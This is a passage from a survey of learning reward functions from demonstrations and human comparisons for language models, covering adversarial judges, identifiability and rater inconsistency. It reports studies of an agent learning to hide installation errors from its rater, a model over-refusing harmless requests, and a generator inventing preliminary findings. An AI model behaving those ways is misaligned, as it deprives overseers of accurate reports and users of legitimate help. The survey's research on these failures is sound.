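Here s′ is the text after the token, s₀ is the prompt, and the sum runs over the tokens of the demonstration. Adding and subtracting V(s) in each term turns it into log π(a|s) + V(s) − V(s′). Over a whole response, all the V's in the sum cancel except V(s₀), which cancels with the formula's last term. This leaves Σ log π(a|s), the fine-tuning objective. The network's scores for each possible next token serve as Q.

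The result assumes that later rewards are not discounted and that the IRL method adds no penalty on the reward. Under those conditions it is close to a restatement, since any policy is optimal for some reward built from its own log-probabilities. Li and colleagues also prove that a small error in the policy implies a small error in the reward, but that proof requires a strongly convex penalty on the reward, whereas the equivalence assumes there is none. The more interesting question is whether the recovered reward is useful.

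Rearranging the equations gives the token's reward as log π(a|s) + V(s) − V(s′). The V terms don't affect which policy is best, so Li and colleagues drop them. That leaves the log-probability, which is never positive, so every additional token costs something and the model can raise its score by stopping early. They correct for this by subtracting the log-probability under a checkpoint saved halfway through fine-tuning:

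reward(s, a) = log π_final(a|s) − log π_half(a|s)

A token whose probability rose from 0.2 to 0.4 in the second half of training earns a reward of 0.69, and one that fell from 0.1 to 0.05 earns −0.69. This reward resembles the one DPO derives from a policy. Maximising it pushes the model further in the direction that fine-tuning was already moving it, which is probably where any improvement comes from.

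In one example, a worker earns $10 an hour and 1.2 times that for overtime. Li and colleagues changed the 1.2 in a correct solution to 2.2. The wrong digit got a low reward, while the rewards of most other tokens hardly changed.

They then tested the reward on four pretrained models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model on 100,000 demonstrations, then trained it further on the same prompts using the recovered reward. GPT-4o rated the final model's responses above the fine-tuned model's 55% to 67% of the time, depending on the model and benchmark. Without the halfway checkpoint, which corrects for length, the figure fell to between 40% and 51%, so that correction accounts for the whole gain. The method gets more from the demonstrations, but it can't detect what fine-tuning got wrong.

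### Training against a judge

The adversarial approach does bring in new information, because the judge compares the model's own attempts with the demonstrations. Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone*, describe a simple version from October 2026 that they call Reinforced Adversarial Learning (RAL). It uses two language models, a generator and a judge, and each round of training has four steps:

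1. The generator receives a prompt and writes several responses, each with some reasoning followed by a final answer.
2. The judge receives the prompt and one final answer, without the reasoning. It outputs a single letter, A for a reference answer or B for a generated one. Its probability for A is D.
3. Each response earns D as its reward. The training algorithm compares the responses to the same prompt and makes those with above-average rewards more likely.
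4. The judge trains on a mixture of reference and generated answers, labelled by where they came from.

Suppose the generator's early answers about South Africa all open with "Great question!" and the contractors' answers never do. The judge can tell the two apart by that phrase alone. Answers without it get a higher reward, so the generator drops it, and the judge has to find another difference, perhaps that generated answers sometimes name Zuma. Bou and colleagues hypothesize that a capable judge will move in this way from superficial cues to the properties that make an answer good.

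RAL uses D itself as the reward because it made training more stable than the log-odds did. Moving D from 0.99 to 0.999 adds 2.3 to the log-odds but only 0.009 to D. However, with this reward RAL no longer exactly minimises the reverse KL divergence.

Reasoning models are hard to fine-tune on reference answers because they write many tokens before answering, and the references don't include those tokens. Calculating how likely the model is to reach a given answer would require adding up the probabilities of every line of reasoning that could lead there. *Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) shows that one can maximise the likelihood of the experts' answers indirectly, by repeatedly raising the reward of expert answers, lowering the reward of the model's answers, and retraining the model on the updated reward.

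Their system, RARO, from November 2025, gives the judge an easier task. The judge sees an expert answer and a generated answer to the same question, reasons about them, and then either says which one is the expert's or declares a tie. The generator earns a full reward if the judge picks its answer and a partial reward for a tie. The same language model serves as both judge and generator.

A third system learns from experts' reasoning as well as their answers. In *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025) train a judge on complete expert solutions and use log D − log(1 − D) as the reward, where D is the judge's output. The judge can score every token, every fifteenth token, or only the end of a solution.

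### How well the learned rewards work

Bou et al. and Cai et al. both included tasks with checkable answers. They withheld the checker from their own methods and trained a comparison method directly on it. In Countdown, the model must write an arithmetic expression that reaches a target number. DeepMath is a collection of general mathematics problems. In the chemistry task, the model must work out a molecule's formula from a text description of its structure.

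| Task | Fine-tuning on references | Learned judge | Checkable reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown (RARO) | 40.7% | 54.4% | 57.7% |
| DeepMath (RARO) | 42.3% | 57.5% | 66.2% |
| Four-digit multiplication (RAL) | 0.5% | 94.9% | 93.8% |
| Countdown in code (RAL) | 44.9% | 87.8% | 85.8% |
| Molecular formulas (RAL) | 94.5% | 81.6% | 67.9% |

(The scores for Countdown in code include some credit for readable but failing programs.)

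Cai and colleagues used models with 1.5 billion parameters for Countdown and 7 billion for DeepMath. They also tried several other ways to learn without a checker, such as repeated rounds of DPO with the expert's answer as the winner. The best of these reached 49.3% on DeepMath. For poetry, where no checker exists, GPT-5 preferred RARO's poems to the experts' 25% of the time, compared with 5.9% for the fine-tuned model.

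RAL's results are stronger, and the size of the judge explains much of this. On multiplication, a judge the same size as the generator (0.6 billion parameters) brought accuracy to 86%, and a 4-billion-parameter judge closed the gap with the checkable reward. On Countdown in code, a judge the same size as the generator (1.7 billion parameters) reached only 71.8%, and RAL needed a 32-billion-parameter judge to match the checkable reward. RAL's small leads on multiplication and Countdown are within the margin of error, and it trained for longer than the methods it was compared with, so these results show a match rather than an advantage.

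On the chemistry task, RAL has a real lead over the checkable reward. Bou and colleagues suggest that this is because a checker gives every wrong attempt the same score, so the generator learns nothing from a prompt when all its attempts are wrong. A judge can still rate one wrong formula above another. Plain fine-tuning, which used no reasoning, beat both methods on this task but failed almost completely on multiplication. Part of RAL's advantage on multiplication therefore comes from letting the model work through the problem.

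Bou and colleagues report the best accuracy each run reached on the evaluation set, and finding that point requires a checker. On a task without one, a developer would need another way to decide when to stop training.

Fanconi and colleagues tested three models on school mathematics, general science and medical questions. With the best scoring density for each combination of model and subject, their method beat fine-tuning in seven of nine combinations. The largest gain for Qwen2.5-7B was in school mathematics, from 70.1% to 85.8%. Scoring only the end of the solution usually worked best. When the judge scored every token, the same model fell to 38.4%, apparently because the judge's errors on individual tokens added up to a noisy reward.

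Their token-level scores are more useful for finding mistakes. Fanconi and colleagues inserted one error into each of many correct solutions and looked for the sharpest drop in reward. For the best model, this drop was within one token of the error 66% of the time, compared with 12% by chance.

### Where the loop breaks

A judge trained to tell demonstrations from a model's own responses learns whatever separates them, and the easiest difference to learn is often style. Sun and van der Schaar encountered this problem when they used GPT-4 to write demonstrations for much smaller models. To tell GPT-4's responses from the small model's, a judge could rely on the verbs and formatting that GPT-4 uses often. A model trained on that judge's reward would learn to sound like GPT-4 without being any more helpful.

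Sun and van der Schaar therefore fine-tuned the small model on the demonstrations, then trained the judge to tell the model's responses after fine-tuning from its responses before. Both sets of responses come from nearly the same model, so fewer irrelevant differences remain. An ideal judge of this kind would output log π_final − log π₀, which is very nearly Li and colleagues' reward. Sun and van der Schaar used their judge to pick the best of several responses. On requests for help, GPT-4 preferred these picks to the fine-tuned model's ordinary responses 93% of the time, and rated them about as good as picks made by a reward model trained on human comparisons. However, GPT-4 had also written the demonstrations, and may favor responses that resemble its own.

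Fanconi and colleagues address the same problem by changing the labels. They count a generated solution as a good example if its final answer agrees with the expert's, and they add corrupted expert solutions to the bad examples, so style no longer reveals the label. This works well where each question has one right answer, but it would not work for a task like writing a bedtime story. Even where it works, comparing answers is already close to having a checker.

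Even a judge that ignores style rewards resemblance to the demonstrations, which can differ from quality. Bou and colleagues trained a generator to write abstracts for US medical research grants from the title alone. People with or studying for a biomedical doctorate saw a real abstract beside a generated one and had to identify the fake. They chose wrongly 55% of the time for RAL's abstracts, compared with 21% to 37% for those from three leading commercial models. The abstracts became more coherent during training, but they also began to cite preliminary findings that the generator did not have. Real applications cite such findings, so a judge that scores only resemblance to real applications rewards inventing them.

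If the judge becomes too strong too early, it gives every generated answer a D close to zero, and the reward no longer separates the generator's better attempts from its worse ones. To prevent this, RAL pauses the judge's training whenever its recent accuracy passes a threshold, 90% for multiplication and 75% for the other tasks. When the generator gets good, the judge can only guess, which makes the reward noisy, so RARO allows ties. Without ties, RARO's accuracy on DeepMath with the smallest model fell from 41.3% to 38.6%.

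The generator can also return to old tricks once the judge no longer recognizes them. Both RARO and the grant-writing version of RAL therefore keep showing the judge old answers. Without these, RARO scored about six percentage points lower in the same test. Even with them, its rewards rose and fell repeatedly when it trained on poetry.

Keeping the reward model fixed avoids the instability but risks a worse failure. Choudhury (2025), in *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents*, trained a model on household tasks in a text game, using a learned reward for each step. With the reward model fixed, the model's success rate eventually fell from 82% to 70% while its reward kept rising. This reward was learned from records of success and failure, but the same risk applies to rewards learned from demonstrations. Choudhury's demonstration-based version, which learns to distinguish an expert's steps from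 the model's, came close to the expert's performance in one round of training.

Sun and van der Schaar write in their review that having users write demonstrations at scale is prohibitively expensive. Some fields already have a supply, and Bou and colleagues were able to download more than 45,000 grant records. Elsewhere, researchers mostly use demonstrations written by a stronger language model. RARO used GPT-5's solutions to Countdown puzzles, and RAL used GPT-5.5's. A reward inferred from these demonstrations describes what another model does, and it can reflect what people value only through that model's own training.

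### When the demonstrators differ

So far p has described the demonstrators as if they were one person. Suppose 70% of contractors always write the cautious answer about South Africa and 30% always write the bare name. Then p is a 70–30 mixture that describes no individual contractor. A model that matches p gives every user the cautious answer 70% of the time, regardless of which answer that user prefers.

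If we treat these demonstrations as the choices of a single Boltzmann-rational person with β = 1, the inferred reward for the cautious answer is log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, higher than for the bare name. That is a mild preference, and perhaps no contractor holds it. The figure reflects how many contractors write each answer rather than how strongly any of them prefers it. A contractor who writes ten times as many demonstrations also counts ten times as much. Habits affect the figure too, since some of the 30% may prefer the cautious answer but dislike typing it.

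The choice between the two KL divergences matters only when the model cannot reproduce the mixture exactly, since both are zero when it can. Suppose, for example, that half the demonstrators write answers of about 5 words and half write about 25, each group with a standard deviation of 2, and the model can only produce lengths that follow a single bell curve.

| Model's answer lengths | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
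|---|---|---|
| Centred on 15 words, standard deviation 10 | 0.9 | 3.6 |
| Centred on 5 words, standard deviation 2 | 24 | 0.7 |

Minimising the forward divergence selects the wide curve, which covers both groups but is centred on a length that almost nobody writes. Minimising the reverse divergence leads to copying one group and ignoring the other. Neither outcome is obviously fairer, because the wide curve gives many people an answer that suits no one, while copying one group suits half of them completely.

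Real language models are far more flexible than a bell curve, and fine-tuning one on the 70–30 contractors would probably produce roughly a 70–30 split. But training the fine-tuned model further, with log p as a fixed reward, could nearly eliminate the minority's answer, even though nobody decided it was wrong. With a KL penalty of weight τ = 0.2, the formula for the best policy gives the cautious answer a probability of 99.4%.

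A judge that keeps training counteracts this. If the generator drifts to 90% cautious answers, the ideal judge's D is 0.44 for a cautious answer and 0.75 for a bare name, because bare names are now rarer among generated answers than among the references. The reward then favours bare names until the generator's proportions match those of the references. This only works while the generator still produces some bare names. Once it stops, the judge has none to reward, and the generator keeps giving the majority's cautious answer.

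Bou and colleagues saw both patterns when they trained a generator on abstracts from biomedical papers without telling it the field. With a frozen judge, 125 of the last 128 abstracts were about microplastics and Pacific oysters. When the judge trained alongside the generator, the generator moved to biomedical topics, and the variety of its abstracts dipped, then returned to about where it started. This is encouraging for keeping a range of topics, but it is weaker evidence about a range of values because the experiment had no demonstrators who disagreed about what a good abstract is.

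None of these methods takes the demonstrator's identity as an input. The judge learns whether somebody in the group would have written an answer, so a bare name raises its D in the same way whether it came from the 30% or from a tired member of the 70%.

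## What one rater's choices cannot determine

Even unlimited data from one person with settled values would not fully determine that person's reward. In statistical terms, the reward is not identifiable. For example, a reward of zero everywhere passes Ng and Russell's test for optimal behaviour whatever the person does, so longer observation can't rule it out.

Comparisons can at least rule out a reward of zero for every response. With that reward, the Bradley–Terry model would predict a 50% chance of picking either response, so a rater who picks the cautious Ramaphosa answer over the bare name 73% of the time must see some difference between them. But the choices don't determine how large that difference is.

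### The zero point and the scale

Adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt doesn't change the choices the Bradley–Terry model predicts, because the amount cancels out, as it does in the derivation of DPO. Rewards of 2, 1 and 0 for the cautious answer, the bare name and the Zuma answer lead to the same predictions as 102, 101 and 100. The amount added can differ from prompt to prompt. Liu and colleagues therefore recommend either fixing a convention or interpreting the reward model only through the comparisons and rankings it implies.

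The choices also cannot determine the scale of the reward, because they depend only on the product of β and the reward gap. A 73% choice rate fits β = 1 with a gap of 1 and β = 2 with a gap of 0.5 equally well. Under the first explanation, the rater cares more about the difference but chooses less reliably for a given gap. More comparisons would give a more precise estimate of the choice rate but would not distinguish the two explanations.

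The scale of the reward matters when training weighs reward against something else. In the earlier two-answer example, the policy initially gave the Ramaphosa answer 40% of the time, and a reward gap of 1 with a KL penalty of weight τ = 1 raised this to 64%. If the rater's β is really 2, the gap is 0.5, and the best policy under the same penalty gives that answer only 52% of the time. A developer can correct for this without knowing β by trying several values of τ and keeping the one that works best.

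The *relative* sizes of the gaps are identifiable, but only because the rater sometimes makes mistakes. A rater who never errs reveals only an order. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with a safe action that pays 0 and a risky one that has an even chance of losing 10 or winning a prize. An error-free rater who compares outcomes ranks the prize first, the safe result second and the loss last, whether the prize is 9 or 11. But the risky action has the higher expected reward only if the prize is 11.

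If the rater makes Boltzmann-rational mistakes, the learner can infer the missing sizes of the reward gaps, because the rater errs more often when two options are close. This depends heavily on the mistakes following the formula. Suppose a rater instead picks the better response 90% of the time, however far apart the two are. The learner would infer a gap of 2.2 between the cautious answer and the bare name, and another 2.2 between the bare name and the Zuma answer. The gap between the cautious answer and the Zuma answer should then be 4.4, but comparing them directly would also give 2.2. In this case, the learner could at least tell from the mismatch that the formula is wrong.

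### When the ambiguity is harmless

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) give a general test in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. Ambiguity is harmless for a given purpose if every reward that fits the data leads to the same result. The free constant and the free scale are harmless when the purpose is to find the best response to each prompt, because neither changes which response ranks first.

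For tasks with many steps, the free constant generalizes to a larger family of reward changes called potential shaping. Potential shaping assigns any number Φ(s) to each state, with zero for states that end the task, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. In the discounted sum over a whole trajectory, the added terms cancel except for −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. The total reward of every trajectory from the same start therefore changes by the same amount, and the best policy stays the same. The constant for each prompt is the special case in which the starting state is the prompt.

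Skalse and colleagues worked out what unlimited data of various kinds would leave free, treating β as known.

| Data from one person | What remains free |
|---|---|
| Behaviour of a perfect expert who sometimes takes each of the best actions | Any change that keeps the same actions best |
| Behaviour of a Boltzmann-rational expert | Potential shaping, and how an action's average reward divides among its possible outcomes |
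| Boltzmann-rational comparisons of whole trajectories | Potential shaping, and the rewards of events that cannot happen |
| Error-free comparisons of whole trajectories | At least the shaping and impossible events above, and the scale |

All of these except the error-free comparisons always contain enough information to find an optimal policy in the environment the data came from.

That conclusion doesn't always hold when tasks can end early. Knox and colleagues consider a grid in which each step gives a reward of -1 until the agent reaches a goal. Adding 2 to every step's reward makes it +1, and the best policy is then to avoid the goal forever. If raters only compare clips of equal length, their choices fit both rewards. Skalse and colleagues avoid the problem by letting raters compare clips of different lengths, which determines the constant. The problem also doesn't arise when a reward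 model gives each complete response one score, but it does when individual tokens get rewards. Li and colleagues' recovered reward favoured stopping early until they corrected it for length.

Ambiguity is more harmful when the environment changes. Suppose braking on a dry road stops the car 90% of the time and causes a skid 10% of the time. A driver who assigns +1 to stopping and −9 to skidding gets an average of 0 from braking. An imaginary driver who assigns −1 to stopping and +9 to skidding also gets an average of 0, and the two behave identically on dry roads. On ice, where half of all attempts end in a skid, braking is worth −4 to the first driver and +4 to the second.

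Skalse and colleagues proved that, for any action whose outcome probabilities change in a new environment, a reward that fits the old behaviour perfectly can give any average value there. This weakens the argument that a reward is worth inferring because it transfers to new settings. The proof requires a reward that depends on the action's outcome, and it covers data derived from the long-run values of actions, which includes demonstrations. A rater who compared a clip of a skid with a clip of a stop would expose the second driver immediately.

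The scale of rewards also matters when they are added, even with one rater. For example, a developer might fit one reward model to a rater's judgments of helpfulness and another to the same rater's judgments of safety, then add the two rewards.

| | Helpfulness | Safety | Sum | Sum if helpfulness counts double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Response B | 1 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 3.5 |

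If the rater was hurried when judging helpfulness and had a β of 0.5 rather than 1, the last column is correct, and A scores higher instead of B. The developer cannot tell from either set of comparisons whether this happened, but can find out by asking the rater which response is better overall.

### Separating values from mistakes

The rationality parameter β is a very simple account of how a person's values turn into choices. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, allow any account at all. They call it a planner, meaning a rule that takes a reward function and returns behaviour, with whatever biases the person has. An explanation of a person is then a planner and a reward, and it fits if the planner turns that reward into the behaviour we observe. Take a rater who always picks the cautious answer. All of these explanations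 fit:

- The rater values caution and chooses well.
- The rater values nothing and picks cautious answers by reflex.
- The rater values only making the very choices that they do make.
- The rater hates caution and reliably picks the worse answer.

The Bradley–Terry model already allows the last one, since β = −1 with a gap of −1 also predicts a choice rate of 73%. Developers exclude it by requiring β to be positive, a sensible assumption for which the choices provide no evidence.

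In general, any reward is consistent with any behaviour, because one can always assume a planner that ignores the reward and produces that behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann combine this with an earlier theorem to show how large a policy's regret, the amount by which it falls short of the best policy, could be. For any policy a machine follows, some reward consistent with the person's behaviour gives that policy at least half the greatest possible regret.

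Preferring simple explanations does not reliably single out the sensible one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. Given the shortest program for any pair that fits, a few more lines can run it, record the resulting behaviour, and output a zero reward with a planner that just produces that behaviour. This "reflex" explanation is therefore almost as short as the shortest explanation of any kind. Putting a minus sign on both the reward and the planner also takes only a few lines, so a sensible explanation and its exact opposite are about equally simple.

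They then argue that the sensible explanation is considerably longer than the degenerate ones. It has to specify every bias, including why irrelevant numbers seem to influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. It also has to settle what counts as a bias, and people disagree about that, sometimes even with themselves.

This last step is a conjecture, and the weakest part of the argument. Human behaviour is complicated, and a full account of someone's values and biases might be the shortest way to generate it. One could also construct a degenerate physics with a single law that lists everything that ever happens, but few physicists would conclude from this that simplicity is a poor guide to the laws of nature. The problem of the two minus signs doesn't depend on the conjecture. A physicist can ignore a double negation because it doesn't change the predictions,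 but someone who plans to maximise the inferred reward needs to know its sign.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that inference needs what they call normative assumptions, about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. People evidently share some of these assumptions, since they often agree about when someone is being irrational. One reply is that researchers can test such assumptions by giving people a known goal, watching them choose, and seeing which model of the chooser predicts best.

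### Judging by regret

Knox and colleagues ran a test of this kind in 2022. They taught people recruited online to play a game in which a van crosses a 10-by-10 grid. Reaching the destination earned $50, hitting a sheep cost $50, and most steps cost a dollar or two. The players then compared pairs of short clips of the van. Because the researchers had set the rewards, they could check competing models of the rater against 1,812 judgments from 50 people.

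The usual model for clips applies the Bradley–Terry formula to the sum of the rewards within each clip. Knox and colleagues' alternative uses the clip's regret, or how much worse the van did than it could have done:

regret = V(start) − [sum of rewards in the clip + V(end)]

V is the total reward that perfect play would earn from a given position. This version assumes that the outcome of each action is certain. Suppose a van takes two steps in each of two clips, and each step has a reward of −1. In the first clip the van drives towards its destination, and in the second it drives away. The rewards in each clip sum to −2, so the usual model predicts that each clip will be chosen half the time. The regrets are 0 and 4, because the van in the second clip wastes two steps and needs two more to get back to where it started. The regret model therefore predicts that 98% of choices will favour the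 first clip.

The regret model predicted people's judgments modestly better, with an average loss of 0.57 compared with 0.62 for summed reward and 0.69 for guessing. A loss of 0.57 means that the model typically gave people's actual answers a probability of about 57%. With training sets of about 18 to 90 judgments, the regret model led to a near-optimal policy more often than the summed-reward model did. With 180 or more, both models always led to one, though the researchers had collected some of the clips specifically to help the summed-reward model.

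Such experiments reduce the problem that Armstrong and Mindermann raised but don't remove it. Knox and colleagues had to assume that players adopted the dollar amounts as their goal. They also discarded everyone who preferred hitting a sheep to not hitting one, reasoning that these players had misunderstood the game or weren't paying attention. This was surely right, but it meant deciding which choices were mistakes before looking at what the choices revealed. Applying the result outside the game also requires assuming that people judge chatbots roughly as they judge the vans in the game.

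*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) shows that if people judge by regret but the developer assumes they judge by summed reward, the learner recovers the advantage of each action, which is minus its regret. In every state, the best action has an advantage of 0 and all others have negative advantages. A policy trained to collect as much advantage as possible therefore picks the best action every time, as it would with the true reward. This helps explain why the summed-reward assumption works so well in practice even though it is a poor model of human judgment.

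The mistake becomes harmful when the learned advantages contain errors. If the best action in some state scores slightly above 0, the policy may loop through that state indefinitely. Advantages also depend on the layout of the environment. If a road on the van's grid closes, the original dollar amounts remain correct, but the old advantages still direct the van towards the closed road.

Both models make the same predictions when a rater compares two complete responses to one prompt, because the responses start in the same place and nothing comes after them. The models' predictions differ for conversations with several turns. Developers usually train the language model to maximise the score of its next reply, as if the conversation ended there. Knox and colleagues point out that this is reasonable if the score is an advantage, since an advantage already accounts for what comes later.

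### Options the person never considered

With demonstrations, more data can worsen the error that Jeon and colleagues warned about, where the learner assumes the wrong set of options. Suppose a contractor's rewards for the three South African answers are 2 for the cautious answer, 1 for the bare name and 0 for the Zuma answer, but the contractor never thinks of adding a caution. With β = 1, the contractor writes the bare name 73% of the time and the Zuma answer 27%. A learner that assumes the contractor considered all three options correctly infers that the bare name is better than the Zuma answer by 1. But it also infers that the cautious answer, the contractor's favourite, is the worst of the three. Each new demonstration without a caution lowers the estimated reward of the cautious answer, which falls without limit as the data grows.

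### Raters who see only part of what happened

A rater may see every option and still not know what the system did. An AI agent might search the web or edit files before it reports back, and the rater judges the report. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) model such a rater as forming a belief about what happened, then choosing Boltzmann-rationally by the average reward under that belief. Standard RLHF assumes the rater saw everything, so it learns how good each outcome looks to the rater, not how good it is.

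In one example, an agent installs software and can hide any error messages. A failed installation with a visible error is worth −5, a hidden failure is worth −6, and not attempting the installation is worth 0. When the log is empty, the rater thinks there is a 10% chance of a hidden failure and a 90% chance that the agent never tried. The rater therefore values an empty log at −0.6, higher than a visible error, so RLHF teaches the agent to hide its failures even though a hidden failure is worse than a visible one.

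Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. The policy looks better to the rater because it increases how much the rater overestimates it. The opposite problem is overjustification, where the policy gives up true reward to keep the rater from underestimating it. For example, to prove that it did the work, an agent might fill the log with details that the user would rather not read. Lang and colleagues proved that at least one of these problems must occur when RLHF selects a suboptimal policy and rejects the truly optimal ones, provided that what happened fully determines what the rater sees.

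Even a developer who knows the rater's beliefs can't always correct for them. A successful installation looks the same whether or not the agent suppressed error messages, so the rater's choices determine only the average reward of the two cases. Any reward that preserves this average fits the data, including one that strongly favours suppressing messages. Lang and colleagues tested the correction on four small problems with a simulated rater. Standard RLHF missed the best policy in all four. The corrected version found it in three, but they attributed one of those successes to luck because the reward was still ambiguous.

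They also proved a reassuring result about small errors. If the feedback leaves no such ambiguity, and the developer's assumptions about the rater's beliefs are off by a small amount ρ, then

error in the inferred reward ≤ ρ · K · (size of the true reward)

where K depends on the rater's beliefs. Halving the error in the assumptions halves the bound. But K can be very large when two different rewards would produce almost the same choices. The theorem also covers only errors about beliefs. An error about β rescales the whole reward, while leaving out a single option can produce an unlimited error, as it did for the contractor.

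### Reconstructing a trained model's objective

An inferred reward is easier to check when it comes from a trained language model instead of a person. *IR³* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) estimates the reward in the DPO formula from a model's responses, without using its probabilities. For each prompt, it takes one response from the trained model and four from the model before RLHF, then trains a reward network to identify the trained model's response. The ideal network's score is log[π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)] plus an unknown constant for each prompt, so the reward's zero point for each prompt is still undetermined.

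Beigi and colleagues tested the method on policies trained with five known reward models, comparing each reconstructed reward with the original. The two ranked a pair of responses the same way 84% to 88% of the time, and their rank correlation was between 0.81 and 0.89. (The paper's introduction gives 0.89 as the minimum, which its own results contradict.) When new policies were trained on the reconstructed rewards, GPT-4 preferred their responses to those of the original policies 46% to 49% of the time, where 50% would mean no overall preference.

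Doubling the data from 50,000 to 100,000 pairs of responses raised agreement only from 87.8% to 88.1%, so lack of data isn't the main source of the remaining errors. A more likely source is that the method assumes training finds the best possible policy for the reward, when in practice it doesn't.

The method's main use is auditing. Beigi and colleagues broke the reconstructed reward into thousands of features and looked for those that were unusually active in responses that scored well but weren't good. For a model that had learned to write long answers, they found 22 such features, including 5 for unnecessary caveats. In a model that refused too much, penalising the suspect features cut refusals of harmless requests from 23% to 8%. But the search starts from a few hundred examples that somebody has labelled as bad, and that person has to decide whether a line about checking the latest sources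 is an unnecessary caveat.

These results are good evidence that IRL can recover most of what a model was trained to pursue, but they don't show what raters value, because the "true" reward in each test was itself a reward model. If that reward model rewarded length instead of quality, an accurate reconstruction would do the same.

### Adding up rewards across people

Each rater's reward has its own arbitrary zero point and scale. Suppose one rater picks the cautious answer over the bare name 73% of the time, and another picks the bare name 88% of the time. To find the answer with the highest total reward, a developer has to decide how the two raters' scales relate.

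| Assumption | First rater's gap | Second rater's gap | Answer with the higher total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both have β = 1 | 1 in favour of caution | 2 in favour of the bare name | Bare name |
| The second is more reliable, with β = 4 | 1 in favour of caution | 0.5 in favour of the bare name | Cautious answer |
| Each person's best and worst answers are 1 apart | 1 in favour of caution | 1 in favour of the bare name | Tie |

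Both raters' choices fit all three rows exactly. The zero points matter less, because shifting one rater's rewards adds the same amount to both totals and so doesn't change which is larger. But a developer who wants to help whichever rater is worse off does need the zero points, in order to compare the raters' levels of reward.

Economists call this the problem of interpersonal comparisons of utility. Asking each rater better questions about their own preferences doesn't solve it. Skalse and colleagues' results show that even if each rater also chose between gambles, such as a 30% chance of one answer against a 60% chance of another, the zero point and scale of each rater's rewards would remain undetermined. With one rater, the developer could settle the weights of helpfulness and safety by asking which response was better overall. Two raters have no shared overall preference to ask about,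 so the developer has to choose how much weight to give each of them, and setting β = 1 for everyone is one way of choosing.

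## Rater error and models of rater reliability

When two raters disagree, they may want different things, or one of them may have made a mistake. The standard reward model treats every disagreement as a mistake. Researchers have measured how often raters contradict each other and, more recently, how often they contradict themselves.

### How often raters disagree

In *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning*, Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues (2023) reviewed three early RLHF papers from 2020 to 2022, including the InstructGPT paper. Raters in those projects disagreed 23% to 37% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if they had chosen by coin toss.

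An agreement rate alone doesn't show how much of the disagreement is error. Suppose all raters want the same thing and each independently picks the better response with probability p. Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong, which has probability p² + (1 − p)². The 73% agreement among InstructGPT's raters then corresponds to p = 0.84, or about one mistake in every six choices. But agreement would also be 73% if nobody made mistakes and 84% of raters preferred one response while the rest preferred the other.

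Telling these cases apart requires records of who judged what, and some recent datasets include them. MultiPref has 10,461 comparisons by 227 raters, some of them experts in the subject. PRISM, the source of the South African example, links each judgment to a profile of the person who made it. Its 1,500 participants talked to several language models and scored the responses on a 100-point scale. Counting the higher-scored response as the winner turns these scores into comparisons. *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2024) obtained 42,306 comparisons this way from the opening turns alone.

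### Do raters agree with themselves?

Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people will answer questions on which they have no opinion. Philip Converse found that people who were asked the same political questions months apart often gave nearly unrelated answers. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that the same thing happens in RLHF. They think developers should check that raters' responses are preferences before deciding how to combine them. They sort responses into four types, illustrated here with scores that one person gave to the same PRISM exchange on different occasions.

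| Type of response | Example | Scores | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude: the person has no preference | A polite reply to "Hello" | 10, 50, 100 | Exclude it or give it little weight |
| Constructed preference: the person forms a view on the spot | A neutral answer on whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87, 54 | Improve the question and interpret with caution |
| Measurement artifact: the person is confused or inattentive | A reply that just repeats the user's question | 47, 1 | Fix the task or screen the raters |
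| Genuine preference, though perhaps not a settled one | A reply agreeing that nobody who leads an insurrection can be good | 63, 85 | Train on it |

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for near-identical items that the same person had scored at least 15 points apart. They found 136 pairs in PRISM, but only 65 had identical prompts and responses, and the responses came from the same model in only 44 of those. Scores in these 44 pairs differed by 35 points on average. The researchers classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as measurement artifacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference.

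The 44 cases show that some people score the same thing very differently on different days, but the breakdown by type is much less certain. The researchers classified a case partly by whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about that kind of exchange. They decided that nobody could have one about greetings, thanks and similar remarks, so they classified all 18 of those cases as non-attitudes. But somebody might really find a stock greeting charming one day and tiresome the next. The sample also contains only inconsistent ratings, so it can't show what share of all ratings are non-attitudes.

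Ghafouri and colleagues also report that the typical PRISM participant gave conflicting scores to 56% of similar pairs. This figure seems to come from about 44,000 pairs with similar prompts. The 44 exact repeats are safer evidence of inconsistency, because PRISM shows people several responses to the same prompt, and many of the similar pairs may therefore contain different answers that people are supposed to score differently.

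Ghafouri and colleagues used a second dataset, PluriHarms, to test whether rewording a prompt changes its ratings. In PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful it would be to answer each prompt on a 100-point scale. Three pairs of prompts made the same request in different words, and in 17% of cases a person's two ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a rephrased version. In four other pairs, one prompt was meant to be clearly worse than the other, but 8% of the time people rated the milder prompt as more harmful by over 15 points. These percentages may not apply to other prompts, because there were only seven pairs and one researcher decided which requests were equivalent.

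### Removing the inconsistent raters

Ghafouri and colleagues then asked whether inconsistency changes the labels that a reward model would learn from. Three language models sorted the PluriHarms prompts into themes, such as self-harm or privacy. For each person and theme, the researchers calculated

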